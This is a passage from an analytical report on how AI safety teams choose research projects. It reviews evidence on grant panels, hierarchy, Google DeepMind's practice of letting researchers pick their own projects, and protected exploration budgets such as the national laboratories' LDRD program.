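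Panels whose members came from a wider range of engineering fields were more willing to fund novel projects. In an AI lab, though, a panel whose members use different research methods could still lack independent judgment if they all share the leadership's view.

### Specialists, neighbors and strangers

A field experiment at an American medical school suggests that proposals from a minority agenda can fare worse when specialists in that agenda review them, though its supporters might expect specialists to appreciate the work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 evaluators, all accomplished medical researchers. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reading them. They rated each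 proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the greatest distance and the smallest. Proposals were assigned at random, so the difference cannot come from specialists receiving worse ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws, while outsiders see an idea's promise more easily than the reasons it might fail. They also found signs that specialists were better at telling the strongest proposals apart, so their severity may be worth having. But comparing raw scores is unfair when specialists review one agenda's proposals and generalists review another's.

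The ranking also depended heavily on who reviewed each proposal. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest expert's score for each, proposals moved an average of 32 places from their positions in the group's ranking.

They also report that, much as at the engineering firm, a little novelty helped a proposal but the most novel proposals received lower scores. This finding is less secure than the one about specialists, because experimenters can randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. The estimate depends heavily on statistical controls for the topic, the author's record and the way the proposal was written. With these controls, the most novel proposal scores 2.7 points below the least novel. Without them, the gap is only a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues give reasons for trusting the controlled estimate but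 concede that highly novel proposals might really be worse on average.

In most companies, reviewers know whose proposal they are reading, which can affect their judgment. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom-up strategy formulation*, studied innovation proposals at a multinational consumer goods firm. Evaluators favored ideas from people in their own division and facility, especially when the evaluators belonged to a small or high-status unit. Krieger and Nanda found a small preference of this kind among the drug company's audience. Self-described experts on a project's subject also scored it a little higher.

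So specialists were harsh in a blinded process and somewhat generous when they knew the applicants. Blinding may not fully explain the difference, since the studies also measured expertise differently. AI safety teams are small enough that reviewers will usually recognize a colleague's proposal even without a name on it, so favoritism is probably the greater danger for them. If the main agenda has the most people and prestige, its members will supply most of the reviewers, and Reitzig and Sorenson's result suggests they will undervalue work from outside their group.

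Having a panel member from the applicant's own office might not help an unusual project much, though. Criscuolo and colleagues found that a shared office helped conventional projects more than novel ones, although they had expected it to make panels more tolerant of novelty. All employees could see the firm's decisions, so members may have been afraid of looking biased, or of attaching their name to a local project that then failed.

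### When a boss helps and when a boss hurts

The experiments on leader power described earlier tested whether groups solved a problem, without separating coming up with ideas from choosing among them. Keum and See (2017) separated the two in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection* and found that hierarchy had opposite effects on them. They use "hierarchy" to mean supervision by a superior, rather than the chain of approvals in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

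In an online experiment, 101 adults imagined that they were junior managers. About half saw an organization chart headed by a vice president who would monitor and assess their work. The others saw a chart of only fellow junior managers. Everyone then listed ways to protect the environment. People with a vice president above them listed an average of 6.7 ideas, compared with 7.8 for those among peers.

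Participants then chose the five best ideas from a list that mixed their own with 20 that supposedly came from coworkers. Both groups favored their own ideas, but the bias was about 40 percent smaller in the group under the vice president. Coworkers' ideas made up 63 percent of that group's choices, compared with 51 percent of the other's. Independent raters judged the choices made under the vice president slightly more original but no more feasible.

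These effects are modest, and the participants were paid $1.50 to imagine a job. Keum and See used one-sided statistical tests, which are easier to pass, and the difference in the number of ideas passes the usual threshold only after adjusting for the time people spent. Their second study makes the result more believable. It compares 16 brands owned by one fashion retailer, using three years of sales records and designers' ratings of how hierarchical each brand was.

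The more hierarchical brands sold a larger share of what they produced when the items were basic, such as plain trousers, for which designers mostly choose among styles from earlier seasons. They sold a slightly smaller share of trendy items planned months ahead, for which designers have to invent something new. The extremes are more informative than these averages, because hierarchical brands had fewer failures among the trendy items but also fewer hits. Having fewer hits matters to a research leader who hopes for one large success among many attempts.

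The earlier evidence that people propose less when they are watching a leader's reactions suggests that supervisors should stay away while researchers write proposals. Whether they should return when a panel chooses is less clear. Supervision improved selection in the experiment by making people less attached to their own ideas, and a panel whose members have no proposals in the competition has less of that bias to correct. The imaginary vice president also had no favorite idea, so Keum and See did not test the effect of a supervisor with a strong leadership view. Such a supervisor might replace each reviewer's private bias with one that they all share.

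### Choosing a panel's rules

Limiting the number of proposals per meeting is the easiest change, and evidence from actual funding decisions supports it. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest "binning", which means calling a meeting whenever a set number of proposals has arrived. They compared busy meetings with quieter ones but did not test binning itself. A small lab might wait months for a bin to fill, so a simpler version would be to hold a second meeting whenever the list gets too long. Discussing the least familiar proposals first would require no extra resources, and the finding about the order of business gives some reason to try it.

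Reviewers should also record their scores privately before any discussion. Criscuolo and colleagues counted 3,026 comments that employees of the engineering firm had left about proposals on an internal website. Of these, 535 expressed support and only 19 were unfavorable. People who won't criticize a colleague's project in public may not defend an unpopular one in public either. Anderson and Balzer's experiment with residence managers, though it did not involve scoring research, is another reason for leaders to reveal their scores last.

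Funding by separate score would address more directly the penalty that Krieger and Nanda found. A lab with four places could give three to the proposals with the best overall scores and reserve the fourth for the one with the highest transformational score, provided it meets some minimum for feasibility. None of these studies tested such a rule. Krieger and Nanda came closest by showing that the same people rank the same projects differently when they score them separately than when they divide money among them, but they did not show which ranking selects better projects.

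The rule would also work less well the more it was used, because reviewers who know that a single high score can win money will inflate their scores for projects they like, and applicants will learn to promise transformative results. A formula cannot make fine distinctions that the scores don't support. The audience's average scores for the twelve pitches ranged only from 3.3 to 4.0, which is narrow given how much individual reviewers disagreed.

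Another option is to let one reviewer champion a project that the others would reject. According to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), most funding agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores instead, which disadvantages novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In the paper's experiment, scientists chose which proposals to fund. They liked projects that divided reviewers, and taking account of that preference would change marginal funding decisions for 10 percent of projects, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials. The experiment measured what scientists would prefer to fund, which may differ from what would succeed.

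There is some evidence against the premise that reviewers disagree more about novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues tested for this and found that novel proposals scored lower on average, but their scores were no more spread out. If that is typical, a champion rule won't favor novelty as such, because an unusual idea is no more likely than an ordinary one to have a passionate supporter. The rule could still protect a minority agenda if someone on the panel believes in it.

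If panelists could champion as many proposals as they liked, many weak projects would get through, as they do under the any-one approval rule. Limiting the number each panelist can champion avoids this. Suppose each of the drug company's nine panelists could give one rejected proposal $100,000 and three months to produce a first result. This would cost at most $900,000, less than half the award to a single winner. Panelists would have to choose carefully, and after a few rounds the company would know whose choices tended to succeed. None of the studies here tested this either.

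A lab that wants to know whether any of these rules finds better research will have to collect the evidence itself. Criscuolo and colleagues could not observe what the funded projects in their study achieved, and Boudreau and colleagues point out that a proposal's true quality is hard to establish even after the work is done. Panels are also harder to staff on a small team. The drug company had 146 reviewers for 51 proposals, whereas a safety team of 30 may have only a handful of people who could judge an unfamiliar agenda, and some of them will have written the proposals. Such a team may find it more practical to let researchers choose their own projects and have one team lead check them.

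## Letting researchers choose their projects at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team relies on its lead's judgment to approve projects, while other organizations use a panel. The team studies how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its lead, Rohin Shah, said in Google DeepMind's February 2025 hiring post that he generally does not assign topics. Members can work on what they like if they convince him that the project has a decent theory of change and find enough collaborators to move it forward at a reasonable pace.

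Leaders assign people to tasks somewhat more often in Frontier Safety, the part of the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities and develops the company's safety framework. This is sensible because someone has to run the tests even if no one finds them interesting.

Shah wrote that he had no clean answer to how the team sets priorities, because they depend on the skills and opinions of everyone on it. He guessed that his own views account for roughly half of prioritization, through formal authority, persuasion and deference, but called this a "completely made up number." If that half went to one agenda and five others shared the rest equally, the effective number of agendas would be about 3.3. The real figure could be higher, because Shah favors several lines of work.

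He prefers "roofshots" to attempts at a breakthrough. Roofshots are plainly useful projects that mostly need good execution. He also favors work that suits the lab, either because Google DeepMind will probably want to use the results or because the work needs a lot of compute, the best models or confidential knowledge. He used to think the team should do whatever seemed most important, but he changed his mind because plenty of important work suited the lab and other work didn't look much more important.

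### A project the lead doubts

A researcher can go ahead with a project that Shah thinks will probably fail. This is because the project only needs a decent theory of change, even if he thinks another project has a better one.

The team's earlier rule was stricter on this point. According to DeepMind's 2022 hiring post, members had to convince their manager that a project would reduce existential risk "comparably well to other actions you could take". A manager who strongly preferred another agenda could honestly say that the project did not meet that standard.

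A project fails the 2025 rule if Shah thinks its theory of change is broken, no matter how many colleagues want to join it. The rule names no one else who can approve the project, so the researcher has to persuade Shah or change it.

Finding collaborators is in one way an easier test to pass, since a project needs only a few people willing to work on it, even if most of the team thinks it hopeless. But those few may be hard to recruit. Shah wrote that the team was far shorter of people than of compute, and that a given percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. A doubted project therefore has to compete for colleagues' time with projects that the lead likes.

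Whether a researcher can pursue a chosen project can depend heavily on how many colleagues are willing to join. Suppose a hypothetical team has 30 members and a project needs two collaborators besides its proposer. If each of the other 29 would join with probability 0.05, independently of the rest, the chance of finding at least two is 43 percent. If the probability is 0.02, the chance drops to 11 percent. Doubling the team to 60 people at that same probability raises the chance to 33 percent.

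If Shah accepts the theory of change in half of the projects he doubts, a project he doubts has a 21 percent chance of meeting both conditions in the 30-person team with the more willing colleagues, and a 6 percent chance with the less willing ones. These figures are too high if colleagues defer to him, because his doubts then affect both his judgment of the theory of change and their decisions about whether to join.

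In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded around the end of 2025, Shah gave a small example of tolerating work he thinks unnecessary. Critics had complained that the company's frontier safety reports, which explain why it considers a new model safe to release, lacked detail. Shah didn't think they needed much more, but he said anyone who disagreed could join the team and spend time improving them, because its members have that flexibility.

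Research on using AI to automate safety work may be a larger example. Shah told 80,000 Hours that most preparation for this could wait, since working on other things and adapting later would be more efficient. Yet Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory, lists automated alignment research as the work of the team's engineering group. If the label is accurate, people are working on something their lead considers a low priority, though the label may refer only to tools that speed up other projects.

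### Mentoring researchers outside the lab

When a member wants to do important work that does not suit the lab, Shah is more likely to recommend an outside collaboration or mentoring through MATS, a program that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced ones. He wrote in 2025 that about ten team members did substantial mentoring. Over the previous year they had supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

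That averages five researchers and two or three papers per mentor, but the work was probably spread unevenly. Google DeepMind's August 2024 summary of the team's research names seven MATS mentors and describes one of them, Neel Nanda, as especially prolific. His mentoring in interpretability, the study of models' internal computations, had produced more than ten papers. So the outside work may reflect a few busy mentors' interests more than the range of ideas on the team.

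The mentoring has continued. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) count more than 70 pieces of outside work that the team advised in two years. The total may include work other than papers, so it doesn't show whether output has grown.

This outlet gives an idea a supervisor and a chance of publication, but usually not access to the lab's unreleased models or its chips. Many projects don't need these. Those that do suit the lab by Shah's own definition, so members can propose them inside. The projects that fit neither route are those that need the lab's models but have a theory of change that Shah rejects.

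Google DeepMind has also taken up ideas from outside the lab. Asked which external research had helped it most, Shah pointed to AI control, developed at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Control researchers design safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. Shah said his team had always planned to monitor its models, but that Redwood had supplied a good framework for judging how well the monitoring works.

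He also told 80,000 Hours that companies are unlikely to use outside research unless it offers a solution to a problem they already care about, or a way to measure something relevant to it. Researchers whose agenda starts from a different view of the problem will find this difficult. Moving the agenda outside the lab may keep it alive in the field without giving it much chance of influencing the lab.

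### From two teams to one approach

In 2022 DeepMind had two alignment teams. The Alignment team ran many small projects at once and checked ideas mainly by conceptual argument, which was fast but gave less useful feedback from reality. The Scalable Alignment team ran fewer projects and tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models available.

The teams also had different leaders. According to *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment and Shah led Alignment. Within Shah's team, Shah led a project on how AI systems can learn the wrong goals, and other people led the work on capability evaluations, interpretability and causal models of AI behavior. This made it less likely that one leader's doubts would decide what the whole company studied.

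The Alignment team called itself a collection of people with "very different research agendas and perspectives on AI alignment". It encouraged members to discuss their disagreements, and these discussions could count as projects. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members recorded how much they agreed with a list of arguments that AGI would end in disaster. They left their names off the individual answers, which makes it easier to disagree with a boss.

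By August 2024 the two teams had become one team of 30 to 50 people, depending on who counts as a member. Its three big bets were interpretability, frontier safety and amplified oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team also investigated "emerging topics" to see whether any should become a long-term agenda.

One of these topics was grokking, in which a neural network suddenly gets much better on new examples long after it has mastered its training data. In 2022 the Alignment team listed an explanation of grokking among its current projects. The team found an explanation it considered compelling and confirmed several of the explanation's predictions. But by 2024 the work had mostly not improved safety as hoped, and the team decided not to invest more in that kind of research. The idea got a proper test before it lost its resources, as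 internal pluralism requires, but the leaders may not have doubted it at the start.

The team also concluded in 2024 that its three bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with the risk, and it began to revise its overall plan. In its 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind describes the resulting plan as one approach made up of many bets. Shah and Farquhar list seven areas of work. One is interpretability, whose researchers have moved most of their effort away from the method they previously favored.

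The seven areas may be less diverse than they sound, because they belong to one approach and can share assumptions. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the plan assumes AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute and labor. The team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and does not try to solve every problem of superintelligence now. A researcher who expects a sudden jump in capability might object to all seven areas for the same reason.

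The team also wrote in the 2026 post that its main reason for describing its distinctive approach was "to select for candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about this approach". This is a deliberate version of the sorting that Van den Steen's model predicts. People who share this enthusiasm may coordinate better, and the team says that its members still disagree significantly about the best plan. But the preference also makes it harder for someone with an unusual project to find collaborators. In the invented example, a fall in willingness to join from 5 to 2 percent is enough to cut the project's chances by three quarters.

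Members may have less freedom in practice, even though the team describes its way of thinking about research as mostly unchanged since 2025. It still tries to hire excellent people and adapt to them, but it has less flexibility to do so because it has taken on more continuing responsibilities. Shah and Farquhar call the present stage the "midgame", when more of the job is getting safety measures into products. Shah had already told 80,000 Hours that the team increasingly needed people who want to put the obvious solution into practice rather than find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

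### Late to current models

The team admits in the 2026 post that focusing on much more capable future systems has probably made it late to some valuable work on present ones. It gives the example of research inspired by the persona selection model, which is roughly the idea that training picks out one character from the many a language model has learned to imitate.

A reader had raised a similar objection two years earlier, commenting on the August 2024 summary that the team should concentrate more on safety methods it could test on real systems immediately. A team member replied that some of this work was worthwhile, but guessed that doing nothing else would slow research progress by about a factor of ten. The team member did not want this work to be the main activity while models were "still not that capable".

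Shah and Farquhar say the team used to avoid working on current priorities for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team has since created an area called Deep Alignment that works closely with the Gemini teams. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other.

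The 2024 answer may have been right at the time, since it depended on how capable models were, and they have improved enormously since. But the team says it moved too late, even though members could choose their projects. A rule like Shah's can correct a leader's mistake only if some members disagree with the leader and act on it. If most of them share the leader's mistaken assumption, they will choose the projects the leader would have assigned.

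### Evidence from the team itself

Almost everything public about the rule comes from Shah or his colleagues, often in posts meant to attract applicants. Self-description is the weakest grade of evidence, but some of it is more believable because it doesn't flatter the team, such as the admission of lateness and Shah's guess that he drives half the priorities. Outside reporting adds little on this question. Two Google DeepMind researchers resigned in September 2026, but the concerns Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* were about safety risks and the pace of AI development.

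Shah roughly compared productivity across labs. He wrote that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI had produced fewer. He inferred that his team had produced more per person, because Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially larger and OpenAI's was probably about the same size as his until people started to leave.

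Shah called this comparison a "very dumb baseline approach", which seems fair. He gave no counts of papers or staff, and he acknowledged that a proper comparison would include the quality of the papers and the work that labs keep private. Even an exact count couldn't separate the effect of free project choice from the effects of talent, compute or a lab's attitude to publishing. Shah also said that he liked his own team's work more, but noted that this was to be expected because he has influence over it.

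His forecasts are a little more informative. In February 2025 he listed six things he hoped the team would achieve by the end of the year and guessed that it would manage four or five. The July 2026 summary includes results in at least four of those areas, among them a published safety roadmap and research on monitoring models' written reasoning. Experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, had not yet appeared. So a team without general assignments can still make progress on a leader's list, which is encouraging for coordination but isn't evidence about projects missing from the list.

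The most useful evidence would be a record of every project members raised with Shah, including those that failed because they lacked collaborators or his approval. Even that record would leave out projects members never raised because they expected him to dislike them.

### Flat and hierarchical science teams

Research on academic teams has larger samples, though it measures something different from Shah's rule. Xu and colleagues, whose study of flat teams was discussed earlier, began with 89,575 statements of who did what on papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same person did them. Conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing belonged to a leading role, while activities such as collecting data or commenting on drafts belonged to supporting roles. A team's lead ratio, L, is the fraction of its authors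 with a leading role, and it averages about 0.4.

Most papers have no such statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict authors' roles from their publication records and similar information. Its predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ones, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation. The results for 16 million papers published between 1950 and 2015 are based on these predictions.

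Xu, Wu and Evans also adjusted for field, career age and funding when they compared the same person on different teams. The lead ratio remained a significant predictor of all six outcomes they studied. But in *Supplementary Information for Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, they report that it explained only 17 percent additional variance in novelty, compared with 121 percent for short-term citations and 167 percent for how far a paper developed existing ideas. Leading authors also published more when their teams were hierarchical, while supporting authors published more when their teams were flat, so senior people may publish less if they share leadership.

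The result about developing existing ideas depends on a disputed measure, D, based on later papers' citations:

D = (n_b − n_f) / (n_f + n_b + n_r)

Here n_f is the number of later papers that cite only the original paper, n_b the number that cite both it and its references, and n_r the number that cite only its references. If these are 10, 30 and 60, D is 0.2. A high D means that the paper built on earlier work, and a low D means that it displaced that work. D is the disruption index with its sign reversed.

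Missing data can distort D badly. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, n_b and n_r are both zero and D is 1, the most disruptive score possible. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that such errors can bias a study's results. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, also found time-related biases and concluded that the index needs more validation before anyone uses it to evaluate research.

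The disruption result could partly reflect when the papers were published. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half century, which can create misleading links between the index and anything else that changed over the same period. Team hierarchy is one such change, since Xu and colleagues estimate that the share of teams with an L below 0.5 rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015. Their listed controls do not include publication year, although career age may capture some of its effect. The findings on novelty and citations use other measures, so this criticism does not apply to them directly.

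The long-term citation result can only reflect papers from the late 1990s or earlier, because it uses a March 2019 database and counts citations more than 20 years after publication. Xu and colleagues also say that the causes of all these patterns remain unclear. Scientists may choose flat teams when they already have an unusual idea.

The bigger problem in applying the study to Google DeepMind is that L measures who led the work on a paper, not who chose the project. If a researcher thinks of an idea and recruits two helpers, their paper has an L of one third, which counts as hierarchical even though nobody assigned the work. If three people share the leadership of a project their manager chose, L is 1. The study is therefore more direct evidence for sharing intellectual leadership within projects than for letting researchers choose their projects.

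*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which measures power by the length of scientists' careers, also found that flatter teams had more impact. It cites earlier research suggesting that hierarchy can help when tasks are stable and predictable. Some of Frontier Safety's work is repeated testing, so that research fits the exception for Frontier Safety better than it fits the search for new agendas.

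However, removing formal hierarchy may not remove a leader's influence. *Agile team structures may stunt innovation and creativity, study finds* (Kidwai, 2022) describes research on companies that suggests flat teams can develop informal management, with peer pressure that reduces innovation. Shah included deference in his estimate of his own influence, and people can defer to him even if he doesn't assign them topics.

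## Protected money and time for exploration

Freedom to choose a project is of little use if a manager can take the resources back when the main plan falls behind. A protected exploratory budget is money, time or compute reserved for work outside the main plan, and the managers of that plan cannot take it.

Four features make an exploration budget hard to take away. It is a fixed share of something measurable, so it grows with the organization and nobody has to argue for it each year. Someone other than the managers of the main plan decides how to spend it. Awards last longer than the planning cycle, so a project doesn't have to win its funding again before it has results. A rule forbids reclaiming the money or using it for other costs.

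A project that leaders doubt is more likely to survive with longer awards, because it faces fewer budget reviews. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each review, its chance of lasting three years is 73 percent with annual reviews but 28 percent with quarterly ones, even though the leaders are no more skeptical at each review.

### A levy on the US national laboratories

The main long-running example is Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which lets the 17 US national laboratories spend a small percentage of their sponsors' funding on research the labs choose themselves. The labs work mostly for the Department of Energy, on subjects from particle physics to nuclear weapons. The department's forerunner, the Atomic Energy Commission, thought they needed some discretionary work to stay intellectually alive and keep their best people. According to the Department of Energy's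 *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), LDRD spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 projects that year, or about $380,000 each. This was 4.25 percent of the labs' cost base, which is their operating and equipment costs excluding LDRD itself and major construction.

Each lab collects the money by charging the same rate on all its work, including work for other agencies. Congress capped the rate at 4 percent in fiscal year 2000, 6 percent in 2001, 8 percent from 2006 and 6 percent again from 2014. The three nuclear weapons labs (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) now have a separate range of 5 to 7 percent of their national security funding.

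The minimum on LDRD spending may matter more than the maximum. In 2025 the weapons labs, which have a minimum, spent 5.6 percent of their cost base on LDRD, while the other fourteen labs, which have only a cap, spent 2.9 percent. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, spent 0.7 percent, so a cap alone doesn't stop a lab from choosing a very low rate. The minimum may not explain the whole gap, because the labs differ in many other ways and Princeton's plasma physics laboratory reached 5.9 percent without one.

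The Department of Energy replaced its rules for laboratory-directed research and development in August 2026. Under the new rules, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), labs choose projects through internal peer review, technical management review or both. Individual researchers or small teams should independently propose "a significant number" of them. Projects are normally small and last up to 36 months. Federal officials approve a lab's overall program but no longer have to agree to each project.

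The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* gives a breakdown of one lab's spending:

| Type of project | Where the idea comes from | Projects | Share of LDRD spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed research | Staff, within priorities from the lab's strategic plan | 46 | 36% |
| Exploratory research | Technical staff | 193 | 25% |
| Director's initiatives | Senior leaders, who champion a project before the lab invites a proposal | 19 | 22% |
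| Mission foundations research | Staff, in answer to problems the lab has set | 24 | 6% |
| Early-career, center and postdoctoral projects | Varies | 160 | 12% |

Exploratory research is Los Alamos National Laboratory's main channel for purely bottom-up ideas. It cost $57 million, about 1.4 percent of the lab's cost base, so the part of the budget that comes closest to supporting a range of independent agendas is much smaller than the headline rate. Director's initiatives go through peer review but do not compete with other proposals. The previous year, the lab had deliberately increased their number and funding to support near-term priorities.

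LDRD protects a lab from its sponsors in Washington more than it protects a researcher from the lab's director. An AI company that copied the program and put its head of research in charge would have a protected budget, but its leaders could still direct most of the money to the agenda they favor.

The rules against diverting the money are more useful as a model. A lab may not use LDRD money to supplement a task that a sponsor already funds, so a program that has overspent cannot draw on it. With narrow exceptions, a lab also may not start an LDRD project that needs other money to reach its technical goals, so a manager who controls a different budget cannot block the project by withholding funds.

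A research budget can also keep its nominal size but lose value when overhead is charged to it. In the 2006 appropriations agreement, congressional negotiators told the Department of Energy to charge overhead to laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) projects, as it did to other projects. They raised the LDRD cap from 6 to 8 percent so that research would not fall below 6 percent, so overhead could have absorbed a quarter of the money. Congress later barred the weapons labs from spending LDRD funds on general overhead, first as a trial and then permanently. The 2026 rules bar all the labs from charging general overhead to LDRD.

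In 2000 the House Appropriations Committee objected that the labs funded LDRD by taking money off the top of every program, which put it in "a completely protected funding category" at the expense of everything else. The committee wanted the department to request the money separately each year. A few years later its investigators asked the labs' outside customers whether LDRD was consistent with the laws governing their funds. Only a little more than half could reliably certify that it was, but most signed the required statement anyway because they saw no real alternative.

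This complaint is fair, since a levy takes money from people who had plans for it. But the committee's remedy would have left LDRD's budget unprotected, because LDRD would have had to compete with the main programs for money every year.

### Half the patents for a twentieth of the money

In fiscal year 2025, the weapons labs and the Nevada nuclear site spent about 5.4 percent of their combined cost base on discretionary research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LDRD Performance Metrics*, this spending supported 37 percent of their peer-reviewed papers, 50 percent of their US patents and 86 percent of their R&D 100 Awards, which are given annually for new technologies. At Los Alamos alone, a similar share of spending supported 38 percent of papers, 29 percent of patents and all three of the lab's R&D 100 Awards.

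LDRD's share of the papers is about seven times its share of the budget, but this ratio may overstate its productivity because much of the labs' other work could never become a paper. The cost base includes operations, equipment and classified work, while Los Alamos counts only unclassified publications. Suppose a lab spends $100 on its main programs and $5.40 on LDRD. If only about $9 of the $100 pays for publishable research, LDRD makes up 37 percent of all spending on such research, the same as its share of the papers, and so has no advantage per dollar.

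The program may also attract the best staff. Reviewers choose LDRD projects in a competition that rewards new science, so the winners are likely to be people who would publish a lot whoever funded their work. At Los Alamos, 63 percent of postdoctoral researchers charged at least a tenth of their time to LDRD, and publishing is a large part of a postdoc's job.

The labs also assign credit generously. Los Alamos counts a paper or patent as LDRD-supported if it would not exist without initial work that LDRD funded, even if other programs paid for most of the later work. It is also hard to check whether the paper or patent would exist without that initial work, and the people who make that claim run the program.

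Some of the ratios are unstable because the numbers are small. The LDRD share of Los Alamos patents was 54 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025, when the lab received only 31 patents. Over five years, the program supported 70 of the lab's 171 patents, or 41 percent.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won LDRD funding with those who narrowly missed it, and track everything both groups produced afterward. If the unfunded applicants published just as much using other money, LDRD would mostly be changing which account paid for the papers. Such a study could start with the labs' records of proposals and review scores.

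### Long appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of academic biologists, comes closer to such a test. It compared two ways of funding elite scientists. During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appointed scientists for renewable five-year terms while they stayed at their universities. It funded the person and left them free to change projects. The first renewal review was fairly lenient, and scientists who failed a review kept some funding for about two more years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, usually gave shorter grants for projects described in advance and was less forgiving when early results disappointed.

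HHMI appoints people who are already successful, so a simple comparison would give the institute credit for their talent. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked for NIH-funded scientists with similar records. According to the blog of the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), which covered a draft of the study, they compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with two groups: 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and 92 holders of MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects.

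The researchers used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability that HHMI would appoint them. They gave more weight to the comparison scientists who looked most like appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so any constant difference in ability between the groups cancels out.

Based on the comparison, HHMI investigators published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have. They published 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had 35 percent more flops, which the study defines as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age.

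The extra flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because they could come from publishing more. Azoulay and colleagues treat them as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, since scientists who were simply on the rise should have had fewer flops. But suppose a scientist would have published 100 papers without HHMI, including five top papers and ten flops. With the estimated effects, the scientist publishes 139 papers, including about ten top papers and between 13 and 14 flops. The proportion of top papers rises from 5 to 7 percent, while the proportion of flops stays at about 10 percent.

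The study also tracked the keywords attached to the investigators' papers and found that their research changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring more new lines of inquiry. A protected budget for minority agendas is meant to encourage the same kind of exploration.

Selection could still explain part of the result. HHMI's reviewers may notice promise that does not yet appear in a publication record, and if they do, the scientists they pick would have pulled ahead anyway. The appointment also combines a long term, tolerance of early failure, freedom to change direction, expert feedback at reviews, extra money and prestige, so a lab can't learn from the study which of them to copy. Giving a researcher five years but holding them to the original project plan might produce much less.

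These scientists were also not working against an employer's strategy, since HHMI had no main agenda that competed with theirs for staff. In an AI lab, a five-year appointment would need to include compute, or the researcher could pursue a doubted agenda but not test it.

### Free time and slack

Companies often protect time instead of money. 3M has long let technical staff spend 15 percent of their working time on their own ideas, and its standard example of what this can produce is the Post-it Note. In 2004 Google's founders told prospective shareholders that they encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and gave Google News as one result.

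These stories are weak evidence on whether free time is worthwhile, because they leave out how much time it takes and which projects failed. If 1,000 researchers use a full 20 percent of their time for ten years, their projects take up 2,000 person-years. Whether a few famous products justify that depends on what those people would otherwise have made and whether an ordinary manager would have funded the same ideas. The stories also come mostly from the companies, which use them in recruiting.

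Free time gives employees a fixed share of their hours to use as they choose, but it is easy to reclaim. A manager doesn't have to forbid anything if regular work already fills the week. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, joked that the company's 20 percent time was really 120 percent time, because people did it on top of their normal jobs. Under those conditions, employees test only the ideas they are willing to work on in the evenings.

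Los Alamos protects time for exploration more firmly for some of its postdoctoral fellows. LDRD pays its Distinguished Fellows full-time for three years, which gives them considerable freedom to pursue their own ideas. For the Director's Fellows, LDRD pays all of the first year, 66 percent of the second and 33 percent of any third, so that they gradually move onto the lab's main programs. In both cases the free time has its own budget, so no project manager pays for hours spent on other work.

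The closest systematic evidence concerns slack, the resources an organization has beyond the minimum it needs for its current output. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if their department suddenly lost 10 percent of its staff time or its budget, with less expected harm indicating more slack.

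Nohria and Gulati found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. They explain that slack lets people experiment but also reduces discipline over the projects they start, and that the second effect eventually outweighs the first. Their follow-up, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), describes the dispute over slack. Opponents argue that it weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research spending, while supporters reply that some of the experiments it permits lead to important innovations.

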